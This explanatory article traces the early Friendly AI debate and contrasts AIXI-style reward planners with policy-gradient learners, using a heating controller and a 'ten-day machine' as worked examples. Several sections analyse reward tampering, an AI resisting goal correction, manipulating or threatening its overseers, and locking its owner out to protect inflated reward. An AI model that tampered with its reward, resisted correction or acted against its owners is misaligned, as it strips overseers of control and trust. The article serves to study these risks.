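# Agents that plan for reward and learners shaped by reward: two kinds of goal-holder in the early Friendly AI debate

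## The Friendly AI dispute and the vocabulary of reward

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for artificial intelligence that reliably acts for the good of human beings. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, began writing about it around 2000. Until about 2013, people argued on mailing lists, Usenet and blogs and at conferences about whether a powerful AI would endanger everyone unless its designers took exceptional care over its goals. Much of the argument concerned reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually learns to act in ways that bring higher rewards. People on every side said such a system "maximizes reward". The phrase has two quite different meanings, and a warning about AI can be sound under one but doubtful under the other.

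### What the Singularity Institute claimed

Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In April 2001 he sent a draft of the theory to the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list, for comment. The near-book-length version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), came out in June. It defined a Friendly AI by its outward behaviour, as one that does things that benefit humans and does not harm them, regardless of its internal workings. The definition covered systems able to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and anything more capable.

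The institute put its case to general readers in *What is Friendly AI?* (2001). It argued that hostility, kindness and common sense about goals are all absent from an AI unless somebody builds them in, so films are wrong to show AIs as naturally hostile and held down by humans. Its example was an AI in a car factory with one absolute goal, to paint cars green. Suppose the factory switches to red cars. If the AI can foresee the effects of changing its goal, it predicts that it would paint cars red, and it judges that future a failure by its current goal. It therefore resists the change, without any malice. The institute's remedy was to design the AI to treat its goals as uncertain, as something that humans gave it and may correct. The institute expected this to take little work compared with building AI at all, as long as somebody did it in advance.

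The demand to get Friendly AI right in advance came from an assumption about speed. Yudkowsky reasoned like the builder of a toll bridge, who should assume half the expected traffic when forecasting revenue but ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks, when designing the bridge. For Friendly AI, the cautious assumptions were that a self-improving AI might reach superintelligence in weeks or hours and that nobody could forcibly restrain it afterwards. Yudkowsky concluded that the first version must contain no error its makers could not undo. He assumed a very fast rise partly for safety and partly because he thought it was the most likely outcome.

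Together these claims make up the Friendly AI thesis, that a powerful AI will be dangerous unless its designers deliberately and precisely make its goals good for humans. The tone was darker by 2004, when Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* described wiping out the human species as the easier engineering problem, which blind trial and error could solve given enough computing power.

### Who took part, and what the critics rejected

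Seven other people recur in the argument.

- Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed machines whose learning human happiness would reinforce.
- Ben Goertzel was, as Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute introduced him in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), chairman of the AI company Novamente and founder of the conference series on artificial general intelligence (AGI).
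- Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, devised AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans toward reward.
- Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, that nearly all powerful AIs would develop the same few drives.
- Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, held that the frightening scenarios depend on a reinforcement learning design.
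- Tim Tyler made online videos and essays about machine intelligence, among them *The Wirehead Problem*.
- Curt Welch argued with Tyler on Usenet in 2009 over what a reinforcement learner wants.

The participants in the debate read one another closely. When Hibbard answered Yudkowsky in June 2006, he sent the message to four mailing lists at once: SL4 (a futurist list close to the institute), the AGI list, the Extropians' chat list and the World Transhumanist Association's list.

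The critics objected to different things. Hibbard agreed that AI needs deliberately chosen values but disagreed with most of the rest of the institute's approach. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he complained first that the institute ignored politics. He expected corporations and governments to own the largest machines and train them to value profit or power, unless a public movement forced them to accept regulation. He also found no rigorous standard behind words such as "good" and "mistaken" in the institute's guidelines, which left wealthy owners free to define them as they liked. He objected too that the institute's definition of friendliness required an AI that already knew most human minds in depth, hence a superintelligence, and left programmers to choose the values that would guide its learning until then. Finally, he thought the institute's model of intelligence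 as Bayesian reasoning (revising probabilities in the light of evidence) was insufficient, because in his view reasoning emerges from learning, and reinforcement learning is fundamental to intelligence.

Goertzel had warmly endorsed *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and for a time held the title of director of research at the institute. In October 2010 he turned against what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", in an essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies ran. The Scary Idea is a strong form of the Friendly AI thesis, which holds that progress toward advanced AI without something close to a proof of safety will very probably end the human race. Goertzel said he had never seen the argument laid out, so he reconstructed it from four premises. The first is that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. The second is that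 human values are fragile, so a rough copy of them would soon drift into something that doesn't respect them. The third is that a sudden leap in machine intelligence is fairly likely past a certain level. The fourth is that such a leap, from any design without provable safety, would probably produce a system that ignores the human right to exist.

He found the premise about random minds plausible and doubted the others. He replied that human values have changed throughout history and look robust. He thought a leap in machine intelligence was very unlikely before some machine had clearly reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no way to estimate the odds of a bad outcome after such a leap, and he argued that a disaster's being possible does not make it likely. He also doubted that anyone could supply a proof of safety, since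 nobody knows how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal, and a system that runs on realistic hardware will be partly unpredictable. He wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers and robot butlers and study their ethics by experiment. The demand for a written-out argument was fair. His reply on the fragility of human values is weaker, because their survival through changes among humans is little evidence of how a rough copy would fare in a machine.

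The economist Robin Hanson agreed with only part of this. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, he doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. But he expected competition to produce machine descendants with values unlike ours, and he saw little point in trying to prevent that any time soon.

In a later essay, *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, Loosemore objected to people who ask for donations to fight threats he believed did not exist. He argued that stories in which an AI turns monstrous despite every precaution assume that reinforcement learning drives it. If he was right, the Friendly AI thesis was a claim about one kind of design, and judging it requires vocabulary for describing what that design does.

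### The vocabulary of reward, with a heating controller

Suppose a household installs a heating controller that learns. The controller is the agent, and the house and the weather are its environment. Every quarter of an hour it receives an observation, made up of the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and a signal that shows whether anyone is home. It then takes an action by turning the boiler on or off. Shortly afterwards it receives a reward of one point if the thermometer shows about 20 degrees while somebody is home, minus a fraction of a point for any gas burnt.

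The reward channel is the physical or computational route by which the reward reaches the controller, here a thermometer, a gas meter and some wiring. Textbook pictures differ on where the reward originates. In his survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy draws an agent that computes its own reward and, a few pages later, describes an environment that sends it out.

The return is the total reward over an episode, say one day, or over the system's lifetime. Researchers often make later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with a discount of one per cent a step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. This favours getting things done early.

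A policy is the rule that turns what a system has observed into an action, or into a probability for each action. It can be a simple table with entries such as "if the house is below 18 degrees and someone is home, turn the boiler on." But the definition in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also includes policies that search explicitly before each action.

A value function estimates the return still to come from a given situation. At five o'clock the house is cold and empty, so lighting the boiler brings only a deduction for gas. A warm house at a quarter to six has brought no reward yet, but its value is high because the family comes home at six and points will follow. That high value makes it worthwhile to accept the small deduction at five.

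A world model predicts what will follow from each possible action. A heating controller's model might predict that an hour of heating will warm the living room from 16 degrees to 20 on a mild day, but only to 18 in a frost.

The remaining term, "utility function", comes from economics. Omohundro described it as a weighting that gives each outcome a number for its desirability. He argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI, however it is built, will come to act according to one, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel.

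A utility function can rank outcomes by the state of the world or by a signal. Omohundro described a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function ranks outcomes by the number in the register, the robot can do best by raising the number without playing. If the function ranks them by games actually won, raising the number gains it nothing. Tyler gave a similar example of a machine that is assigned to cool the planet and plunges its thermometers into liquid nitrogen. The household's controller can fail in the same way, since its reward depends on the thermometer reading, while the family wants to be warm. Wireheading is the general name for obtaining reward by taking over the reward channel instead of doing the intended task. Reward and utility are easy to confuse because Murphy and others treat pursuing the highest expected return as one instance of maximizing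 expected utility.

Researchers divide reinforcement learning methods into model-based methods, which use a world model, and model-free methods. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, model-free methods look for a good policy by trial and error, without trying to learn a world model.

Whether a system has a world model does not determine whether it considers reward when it acts. A model-free controller may store, for every reading, the return that has tended to follow "boiler on" and the return that has tended to follow "boiler off", and pick the action with the larger return. It cannot predict temperatures, but it uses an estimate of future reward every time it acts. Another model-free controller may store only the policy and act without any such estimate. A world model also does not determine what a system plans for, because the system could score the predicted futures by reward or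 by the actual comfort of the people in the house.

### One phrase, two meanings

Suppose a manufacturer makes two heating controllers. The first is a planning reward maximizer, which contains a world model and the formula for the reward. Every 15 minutes, it predicts the total reward from each possible heating schedule it considers for the rest of the day, then starts on the schedule with the highest predicted total.

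The other controller contains a table. The manufacturer ran the controller through thousands of simulated winters while a separate training program changed the table's entries to make well-rewarded actions more probable, which is roughly how policy-gradient learning works. The manufacturer then froze the table and shipped the controller. The chip does not compute, predict or store rewards. This controller is a reward-shaped learner, meaning a learner whose past rewards changed its behaviour, whether or not it represents reward. A planner that learned its world model and planning habits under reward would also be one.

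An engineer could say of either product that "it maximizes reward", but the meaning would differ. For the planner, the sentence describes how the controller chooses, since without the reward formula it cannot rank one schedule above another. For the table, it describes the factory training that set the entries, and the chip doesn't need the formula to switch the boiler. The difference would remain if the table kept learning in the house. Each reward would change the entries for later choices, but the current choice would still come from the table as it stood. Murphy's diagram of an agent also separates choosing from learning, with a policy that picks actions and a learning algorithm that may update the policy on a slower time scale.

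The two controllers might behave identically in an ordinary week, but they could differ if each were given a switch for a lamp next to the thermometer. If the planner's world model covers the lamp, the planner will predict that lighting it would produce a warm reading for almost no gas, and will turn it on. The table-based controller makes no such calculation, so whether it ever lights the lamp depends on what its training happened to make probable.

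Yudkowsky drew a version of this distinction from evolutionary psychology in 2001. *Creating Friendly AI* describes an imaginary adding machine that wanders among numbers. It meets 63 and adds 4, then meets 65 and adds 2, and an observer concludes that its goal is 67. Then it meets 61 and adds 8, which makes 69. This is puzzling if the machine works out how to reach 67, but not if selection has merely given it separate reflexes, most of which happen to produce 67. Similarly, biologists can say that evolution favours fitness without supposing that any organism calculates it.

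Yet the 2004 paper gives examples of both kinds of goal-holder side by side. The first is an AI whose fixed target is a "reward button". It aims at reward itself, and goes on to fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of its total reward. The second is an AI that its makers trained to make humans smile. Training shaped its goal, but we can only guess what that goal is. It may be a utility function that tiny smiley faces would satisfy.

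Ordinary technical prose does little to distinguish the two kinds of goal-holder. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wrote in the handbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent adjusts its policy with experience and "tries to maximize the return". Hutter and Michael Cohen wrote in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that reinforcement learning lets software "figure out how to maximise the reward". Both sentences describe the planner as well as the table while it was still in the factory.

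The ambiguity surfaced on Usenet in May 2009. Goertzel had described the reward-seeking of typical reinforcement learners as planning for a future that the planner will consider good when it arrives. In *Ben G on reinforcement-learning and the wirehead problem* (2009), Tyler accepted that systems fitting this description would wirehead, but asked whether the description was correct. He preferred to count any system that learns from one or more reward signals as a reinforcement learner, and saw no logical reason why such a system must come to regard reward as its goal. Welch replied that maximizing reward is the only goal such a system has.

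In the rest of the debate, Yudkowsky warned of machines that pursue reward, Hibbard proposed to reinforce machines with human happiness, and Loosemore dismissed the whole picture. In each case, there is the same uncertainty about whether he meant the rule by which the machine would choose or the process that would build it.

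## AIXI: an agent that plans toward reward

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a planner by definition, because its rule for choosing actions is what defines it. The rule is an equation that takes everything the agent has done and received so far and gives the next action. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* introduced AIXI in 2000, when Hutter still called reward "credit", and he expanded the theory into a book in 2005. He wanted to define the best possible behaviour in a world whose rules the agent does not know. He assumed only that some computable process, possibly a random one, generates what the agent perceives.

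### The equation, term by term

AIXI deals with its environment in numbered cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. Its life ends after cycle $m$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fitted the whole rule on one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

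The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter $q$ stands for a computer program, and $U$ for a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Given a program and a list of actions, $U$ prints a list of percepts. Each program is therefore a complete hypothesis about what the agent will see and what reward it will get, whatever it does. The condition under the last sum limits it to programs that reproduce every percept AIXI has received so far, followed by the particular future under consideration. AIXI learns only by permanently excluding programs that get a percept wrong, such as one that predicted a reward of 1 when the reward was 0.

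The term $2^{-\ell(q)}$ weights each program $q$ by its length $\ell(q)$ in bits, and every extra bit halves the weight. If only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12, the shorter has four times the weight of the longer, so AIXI treats it as 80 per cent likely. Hutter took this preference for simple hypotheses from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964.

The sum in square brackets is the total reward from the present cycle to the last, with no discount for delay.

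To the left of the bracket, "max" and "sum" alternate. The agent controls its actions, so the equation takes the best one. It does not control the percepts, so the equation takes a weighted average of them. The two alternate because the agent will have seen today's percept before it chooses tomorrow's action. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) includes among its tests a standard problem that shows why this helps. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives −1 and correctly locates the tiger 85 per cent of the time. If an agent that knows these rules had to fix three moves in advance, the best it could do would be to listen three times, for a total of −3. By alternating, it can plan to listen twice, then open the other door if both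 sounds place the tiger behind the same one, and listen again if they don't. The expected total is then about +2.7.

### Where reward enters the choice

Reward has two roles in the equation. It is part of each percept, so the agent uses it as evidence about which world it is in. It is also the only quantity in the bracket, so the agent ranks futures by reward alone. Observations matter only as evidence about later rewards. The equation contains no term for the task the designers had in mind.

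When AIXI receives a reward, whether 10 or 0, it eliminates the programs that predicted something else. The reward does not strengthen the actions that came before it, and AIXI chooses actions by the same rule in every cycle. AIXI is therefore a planning reward maximizer in the full sense, with the surviving programs as its world model. Several papers from 2011 and 2012 proposed keeping the planning but replacing reward in the formula with something else.

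*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIQI, a model-free counterpart to AIXI. AIQI uses its history to directly predict the return from each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return and occasionally takes one at random.

### What cannot be computed, and two substitutes

Nobody can run AIXI because its last sum is uncomputable. Computing it requires knowing which of infinitely many programs print a given list of percepts. Some programs run forever without printing the next item, and no general method can tell these from programs that are merely slow.

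Hutter (2003) pointed out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that an algorithm could still produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's action, although nobody could be sure when they had settled. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no algorithm can do even this for a standard version of AIXI that discounts rewards over an infinite future. One difficulty is that two actions may have exactly equal value, which is hard to establish. A suitably defined version can be approximated if the agent may take any action whose value is within a small margin of the best.

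Hutter's own substitute is AIXItl. Its designer sets a maximum program length $l$ and a maximum computing time $t$ for each cycle. Each program it searches through is a candidate agent that proposes an action and estimates the future reward it will earn. An inflated estimate could get a program's action chosen, so AIXItl first checks every possible proof up to a fixed length. It keeps only programs for which it finds a proof that the estimate never exceeds the true expected reward, as AIXI's weights define it. In every cycle it runs the remaining programs for time $t$, assigns an estimate of zero to any that don't finish, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

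Hutter proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. It needs a computing time of about $t \cdot 2^l$ per cycle, in addition to the initial search for proofs. For programs of only 100 bits, $2^l$ is more than $10^{30}$. AIXItl still chooses its action by predicted reward, though the winning program may have used any method to propose that action.

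Veness and colleagues gave up much more generality to get a program that runs on a workstation. They replaced the set of all programs with context trees, which predict the next bit of input from the most recent bits, and gave simpler trees more weight. They also replaced the full calculation, which alternates between maximizing and averaging, with a Monte Carlo search that samples futures from the model and concentrates on the promising ones.

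Their largest test was a version of Pac-Man on a 17-by-17 maze with four ghosts. The agent had no map and received 16 bits of observation per cycle, covering nearby walls, ghosts in its line of sight, and food it could see or smell. It lost 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught, and gained 10 for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze. It looked four moves ahead and sampled 500 futures before each planned move. Its predictions drew on the last 96 bits of actions, observations and rewards, less than four cycles of play. It learnt to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to hunt the ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors.

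Planning made little difference in most of the smaller tests, but it made a large difference in a harder tiger problem, where the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and must stand up to open a door. The full search averaged a reward of 3.97 per cycle, while a simpler planner that compared first moves and chose the rest at random averaged −0.97.

These agents keep AIXI's rule for choosing actions, but they apply it to far fewer possible worlds. An agent whose model is built from the last few cycles of Pac-Man cannot work out what would happen if it rewired its own score counter. AIXI considers every computable world, including some that contain the wiring. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as a theoretical upper limit, because brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains.

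### A ten-day machine that can tamper with its reward

AIXI's equation does not distinguish reward for good work from reward gained by wireheading. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of programmers who press a button to reward AIXI whenever it does something they like. AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the button than by finding out what the programmers want, so it would use its intelligence to take control.

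Suppose a machine that chooses as AIXI does runs for ten days. Each day of work earns a reward of 1. The machine can instead spend a day tampering with its reward channel, earning nothing that day. If the tampering succeeds, every later day earns 10. If it fails, the machine goes back to work and does not try again. Let $p$ be the machine's credence that tampering will succeed, which is the share of the surviving weight on programs in which tampering works.

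| Plan | Total if tampering works | Total if it fails | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for all ten days | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tamper on day one | 90 | 9 | 9 + 81*p* |
| Work on day one, tamper on day two | 81 | 9 | 9 + 72*p* |

Tampering on day one beats working when $9 + 81p > 10$, so the credence $p$ must be greater than 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent. It also beats waiting until day two for any $p$ above zero. A longer life lowers the threshold, which is 1 in 8,991 with 1,000 days ahead.

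The machine can choose to tamper even though it has never done so and has never been rewarded for it. A program in which tampering works and one in which it fails may agree about every day so far, in which case the history rules out neither. The machine's observations might help, for example if it has seen a wiring diagram. Otherwise the odds depend on the programs' lengths. Tampering has a higher expected reward than going to work once the odds of success are better than 1 to 80. If there is just one program of each kind, the machine will tamper even if the program in which tampering works is six bits longer than the other, but not if it is seven bits longer.

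Six bits is a very small margin, because program lengths depend on which universal machine the designer picks as $U$, and another choice could easily shift the difference by more than that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that AIXI never comes to act optimally under some choices of prior weights. A prior that favoured worlds in which tampering ends in disaster would keep AIXI at work for all ten days, so it would never discover whether the disaster was real. AIXI will tamper whenever doing so has the higher expected reward across its weighted worlds, but the equation alone does not determine whether it does.

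When the possible reward is large enough, the weights hardly matter. In the software demo *AIXIjs* (2017), an agent on a small grid can step on a special tile that lets it replace all its later rewards with the largest whole number the software handles safely, about $10^{16}$. If success in the ten-day example brought that much reward per day, a credence of roughly one in $10^{17}$ would be enough.

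### Hutter on manipulation and survival

Hutter warned, in the 2003 essay and on pages 238 to 239 of the 2005 book, that a clever enough agent might get more reward by threatening its teachers or playing on their psychology. He regarded this as a problem with any intelligence above the human level, not just AIXI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which cites those pages, illustrates the danger with an agent that operates on a human's brain so that the human will reward it whether or not it helps.

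Hutter was less worried about direct hacking. Where there are no humans to manipulate, for instance because the reward serves survival, he thought AIXI might hack into its own reward feedback but would probably resist, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. He compared this to how most people avoid hard drugs. In the 2012 overview he again answered "likely no" to whether AIXI would hack its reward system, because death would make its long-term reward small. He described many such questions as essentially unexplored. He also denied making a blunter remark about AIXI that Yudkowsky attributed to him.

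The ten-day machine provides a test of this reason. Survival has no term of its own in the equation and counts only because a dead machine collects no reward. Suppose the machine can tamper only on day one, and success destroys it after two days of inflated reward. Successful tampering then brings a total reward of 20, compared with 10 for working all ten days. The machine will tamper if its credence in success is above 1/11, even though success would shorten its life by seven days. Tampering loses its advantage only if the machine would die after a single day of inflated reward. If the machine could choose when to tamper, it would do better to work for seven days and tamper on day eight. Success would then bring 27 in total without shortening its life, and a credence above 1/18 would be enough.

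Hutter's reason is stronger when the machine has a long life to lose. With 1,000 working days ahead and a chance to tamper only on the first, it would turn down 50 days at a reward of 10 a day, because the total of 500 is less than the 1,000 it would earn by working. If it could tamper later, it would just wait until its last 51 days. Since tampering multiplies the daily reward by ten, tampering would have to cut the machine's remaining life to about a tenth before the machine refused an early chance. Hard drugs may well be that destructive, but a machine that controls its reward channel can keep charging its battery, and Hutter's argument does not show that tampering must be so harmful.

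The argument also depends on where the designer puts zero on the reward scale. The probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing percepts. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpreted the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They proved that the agent acts as if death meant receiving a reward of 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative and some action can still lead to positive reward, but it will seek death if all its rewards are negative.

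Subtracting 11 from every daily reward in the example makes a day of work worth −10, the day spent tampering −11, and each later day −1 if the tampering succeeds. The threshold is still 1/81 if the machine must run for all ten days. But if it can switch itself off permanently on day one, it will, because that gives a total of zero and every other total is negative. However, Hutter assumed in 2003 that rewards are never negative, so his reason is consistent with his set-up.

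Martin and colleagues also found some support for his prediction. The longer AIXI lives, the more confident it becomes that it will survive on its present course, but it may assign a high probability of death to actions it has not taken, which could include tampering.

However, if a machine expects to survive tampering, its wish for a long life gives it a reason to act against its owner. Suppose the machine tampers successfully on day one, and its owner will notice and permanently repair the reward channel at the end of day three. If the machine does nothing, it collects 20 in inflated reward and then 7 from work, for a total of 27. If it gives up day two's reward to lock the owner out, it collects 10 on each of the remaining eight days, for a total of 80. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more generally that the prospect of tampering gives a reward maximizer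 a strong reason to preserve itself and deceive people, since anyone who switched it off or repaired the channel would end the inflated reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise holds that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose. Hutter has since co-written the article in The Conversation that warns of advanced AI controlling its own feedback.

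## Policy-gradient learning: reward as a change to parameters

A policy-gradient learner can end up tampering with its reward channel even if it has no world model and doesn't predict reward. Unlike AIXI, which compares expected rewards before it acts, a policy-gradient learner receives reward after it acts, and that reward changes the parameters that produce its later actions.

A policy's parameters are its adjustable numbers, such as the connection weights in a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for all of them together. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the expected return would change if that parameter went up a little. In *Policy Gradient Methods*, Peters and Bagnell define policy-gradient methods as those that adjust the policy directly along this gradient, whereas traditional value-function methods first learn a value function and then derive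 a policy from it.

### Deriving the REINFORCE update

REINFORCE is the simplest widely known method of this kind. Its derivation starts from the expected return. Let $\tau$ be one complete episode, $R(\tau)$ its return, and $P_\theta(\tau)$ the probability of that episode when the policy has parameters $\theta$. The expected return is the average of all possible returns, weighted by probability:

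$$J(\theta)=\sum_{\tau}P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

Changing $\theta$ changes each episode's probability but not its return. The gradient is therefore $\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla P_\theta(\tau)$. The learner cannot calculate this sum because it covers every possible episode and the learner sees only the ones it plays.

A fact about logarithms gets round the problem. The slope of $\log P$ equals the slope of $P$ divided by $P$, so $\nabla P$ can be rewritten as $P\,\nabla\log P$:

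$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_{\tau}P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)$$

Every term now contains the factor $P_\theta(\tau)$, so the sum is an average over episodes, weighted by their probability. The learner can estimate this average by playing episodes.

The formula still seems to require knowledge of the environment, since an episode's probability depends partly on how the environment responds. But that probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so their slopes are zero and they drop out. After one episode, the learner makes this update:

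$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,R\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\,|\,s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t\,|\,s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the overall step size. Moving the parameters in the direction of the sum makes the actions just taken more probable. The return $R$ scales the step, and a negative return reverses it.

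Most versions subtract a baseline $b$, often the average of recent returns, from the return $R$ and use $R-b$ in the update. This does not bias the update. Because the probabilities of the available actions always add up to 1, the slopes of their log-probabilities average to zero over the policy's own choices, and multiplying them by a constant keeps that average at zero. Individual updates do change, however. Without a baseline, a return of 10 makes the action that produced it more probable even if another action would have brought 90.

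Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the average update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward, and that it is proportional to the gradient of expected reward when all parameters share one learning rate. Both results hold for any baseline that does not depend on the action just taken. His proof covered tasks with immediate reward and episodes with one reward at the end. When the reward comes only at the end, every action receives the same credit, which he found made learning especially slow.

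*Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, published in 2000, gave a more general form. In it Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a\,|\,s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The weight $d^{\pi}(s)$ reflects how often the policy leads to situation $s$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ there and following the policy afterwards. The theorem shows that the formula needs no term for how a change in the policy affects which situations come up, so a learner can estimate the gradient from the situations it meets. REINFORCE uses the return actually received as its estimate of $Q^{\pi}$.

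In both formulas, reward multiplies a change to the parameters. The derivation doesn't require the situation $s$, which the policy takes as input, to include the reward. Williams's version for episodes keeps the reward separate from that input. Each parameter has one accumulator that sums the log-probability slopes as the network runs. These slopes depend only on the network's inputs and outputs. The reward arrives at the end of the episode and scales the total. A designer can give the policy past rewards as observations, as in AIXI, whose percepts include rewards, but the learning rule works without them.

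### The ten-day machine as a learner

Suppose the ten-day machine is now a REINFORCE learner that lives its ten days over and over. It makes one choice per episode, which is either to work throughout for a return of 10 or to tamper on day one for a return of 90. For the moment, tampering always succeeds. The policy has a single parameter, and the probability of tampering is

$$p=\sigma(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

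The log-probability of tampering has slope $1-p$, and that of working has slope $-p$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline, an episode of tampering raises $\theta$ by $0.1\times90\times(1-p)$, and an episode of work lowers it by $0.1\times10\times p$. Weighting the two slopes by their returns and probabilities gives the expected gradient:

$$90\,p(1-p)-10\,p(1-p)=80\,p(1-p)$$

The gradient is positive whenever $p$ lies between 0 and 1, so on average the learner moves towards tampering. But at $p=0$ the gradient is zero, however large the reward. The function $\sigma$ never reaches zero, so $p=0$ describes a learner that cannot perform the action. In practice a tiny $p$ has nearly the same effect. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a language model normally gives every possible sequence of words some probability, yet many sequences would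 never appear in any feasible number of samples.

Suppose $p$ starts at one in a million, so $\theta$ is about −13.8. Over 1,000 episodes, the learner has about a 0.1 per cent chance of ever tampering. If it never tampers, it finishes slightly less likely to tamper than when it began, because every episode of work lowers $\theta$ a little.

If the learner does tamper once, the return of 90 adds about 9 to $\theta$ and raises $p$ to about 0.8 per cent, about 8,000 times its previous value. The chance of a second attempt within the next 1,000 episodes is then about 89 per cent. If that attempt comes after 120 episodes of work, it raises $p$ to about 97 per cent. Two chance episodes of tampering are enough to make the learner behave like the planner, although it has never predicted a reward. As Wahi notes, an optimizer can exploit a flaw in its scoring without representing the flaw, by favouring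 whatever scored well.

The planner did not need such luck, because its world model predicted what tampering might bring. It would tamper on its first day if its credence in success was above 1/81. The learner has the same threshold if tampering succeeds only some of the time. Let $f$ be the frequency of success, with a return of 90 for success and 9 for failure. The expected gradient becomes $(81f-1)\,p(1-p)$, which is positive only if $f$ is above 1/81. This threshold applies to how often tampering actually works, rather than to a belief held before acting, as the planner's does. If the planner's beliefs are accurate and the learner has unlimited practice, both favour the same action.

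*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, for policies of the kind used here with two actions and any constant learning rate, the probability of the action with the higher reward approaches 1 as the number of episodes grows without limit. Williams had thought that a learner like this one, with positive rewards and no baseline, would have a lasting chance of settling on the worse action. But practice is never unlimited, and convergence can be slow. In the paper's simulations with four actions, every run at the two lower learning rates converged quickly, but three of the ten runs at the highest rate were still far from the best action after a million steps. The ten-day learner, which starts with a one-in-a-million probability of tampering, needs about a million episodes for an even chance of tampering once, and about 99 million for a 99 per cent chance.

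The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, objects to applying such limits to real systems, because a machine that really tried every action would soon destroy itself. It grants that a learner that hits its reward button by chance early in training will become more likely to hit it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the learner can foresee the effects of pressing it. The arithmetic supports keeping the button out of reach early on, since lowering $p$ delays discovery roughly in proportion. But $80p(1-p)$ does not show whether a learner with foresight would then leave the button alone.

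### Rare hacks in language-model training

Companies now train language models with descendants of REINFORCE on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics and coding. A widely used version, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) explains that a group in which every answer earns the same reward produces no learning signal.

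For the ten-day machine in groups of eight, $\theta$ does not change until one of the eight episodes includes tampering. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the scale of the reward, so the tampering episode gets the same push whether it returned 90 or $10^{16}$. The planner would tamper on almost no evidence if the possible reward was enormous, but under GRPO the size of that reward makes no difference to the learner before or after its first attempt.

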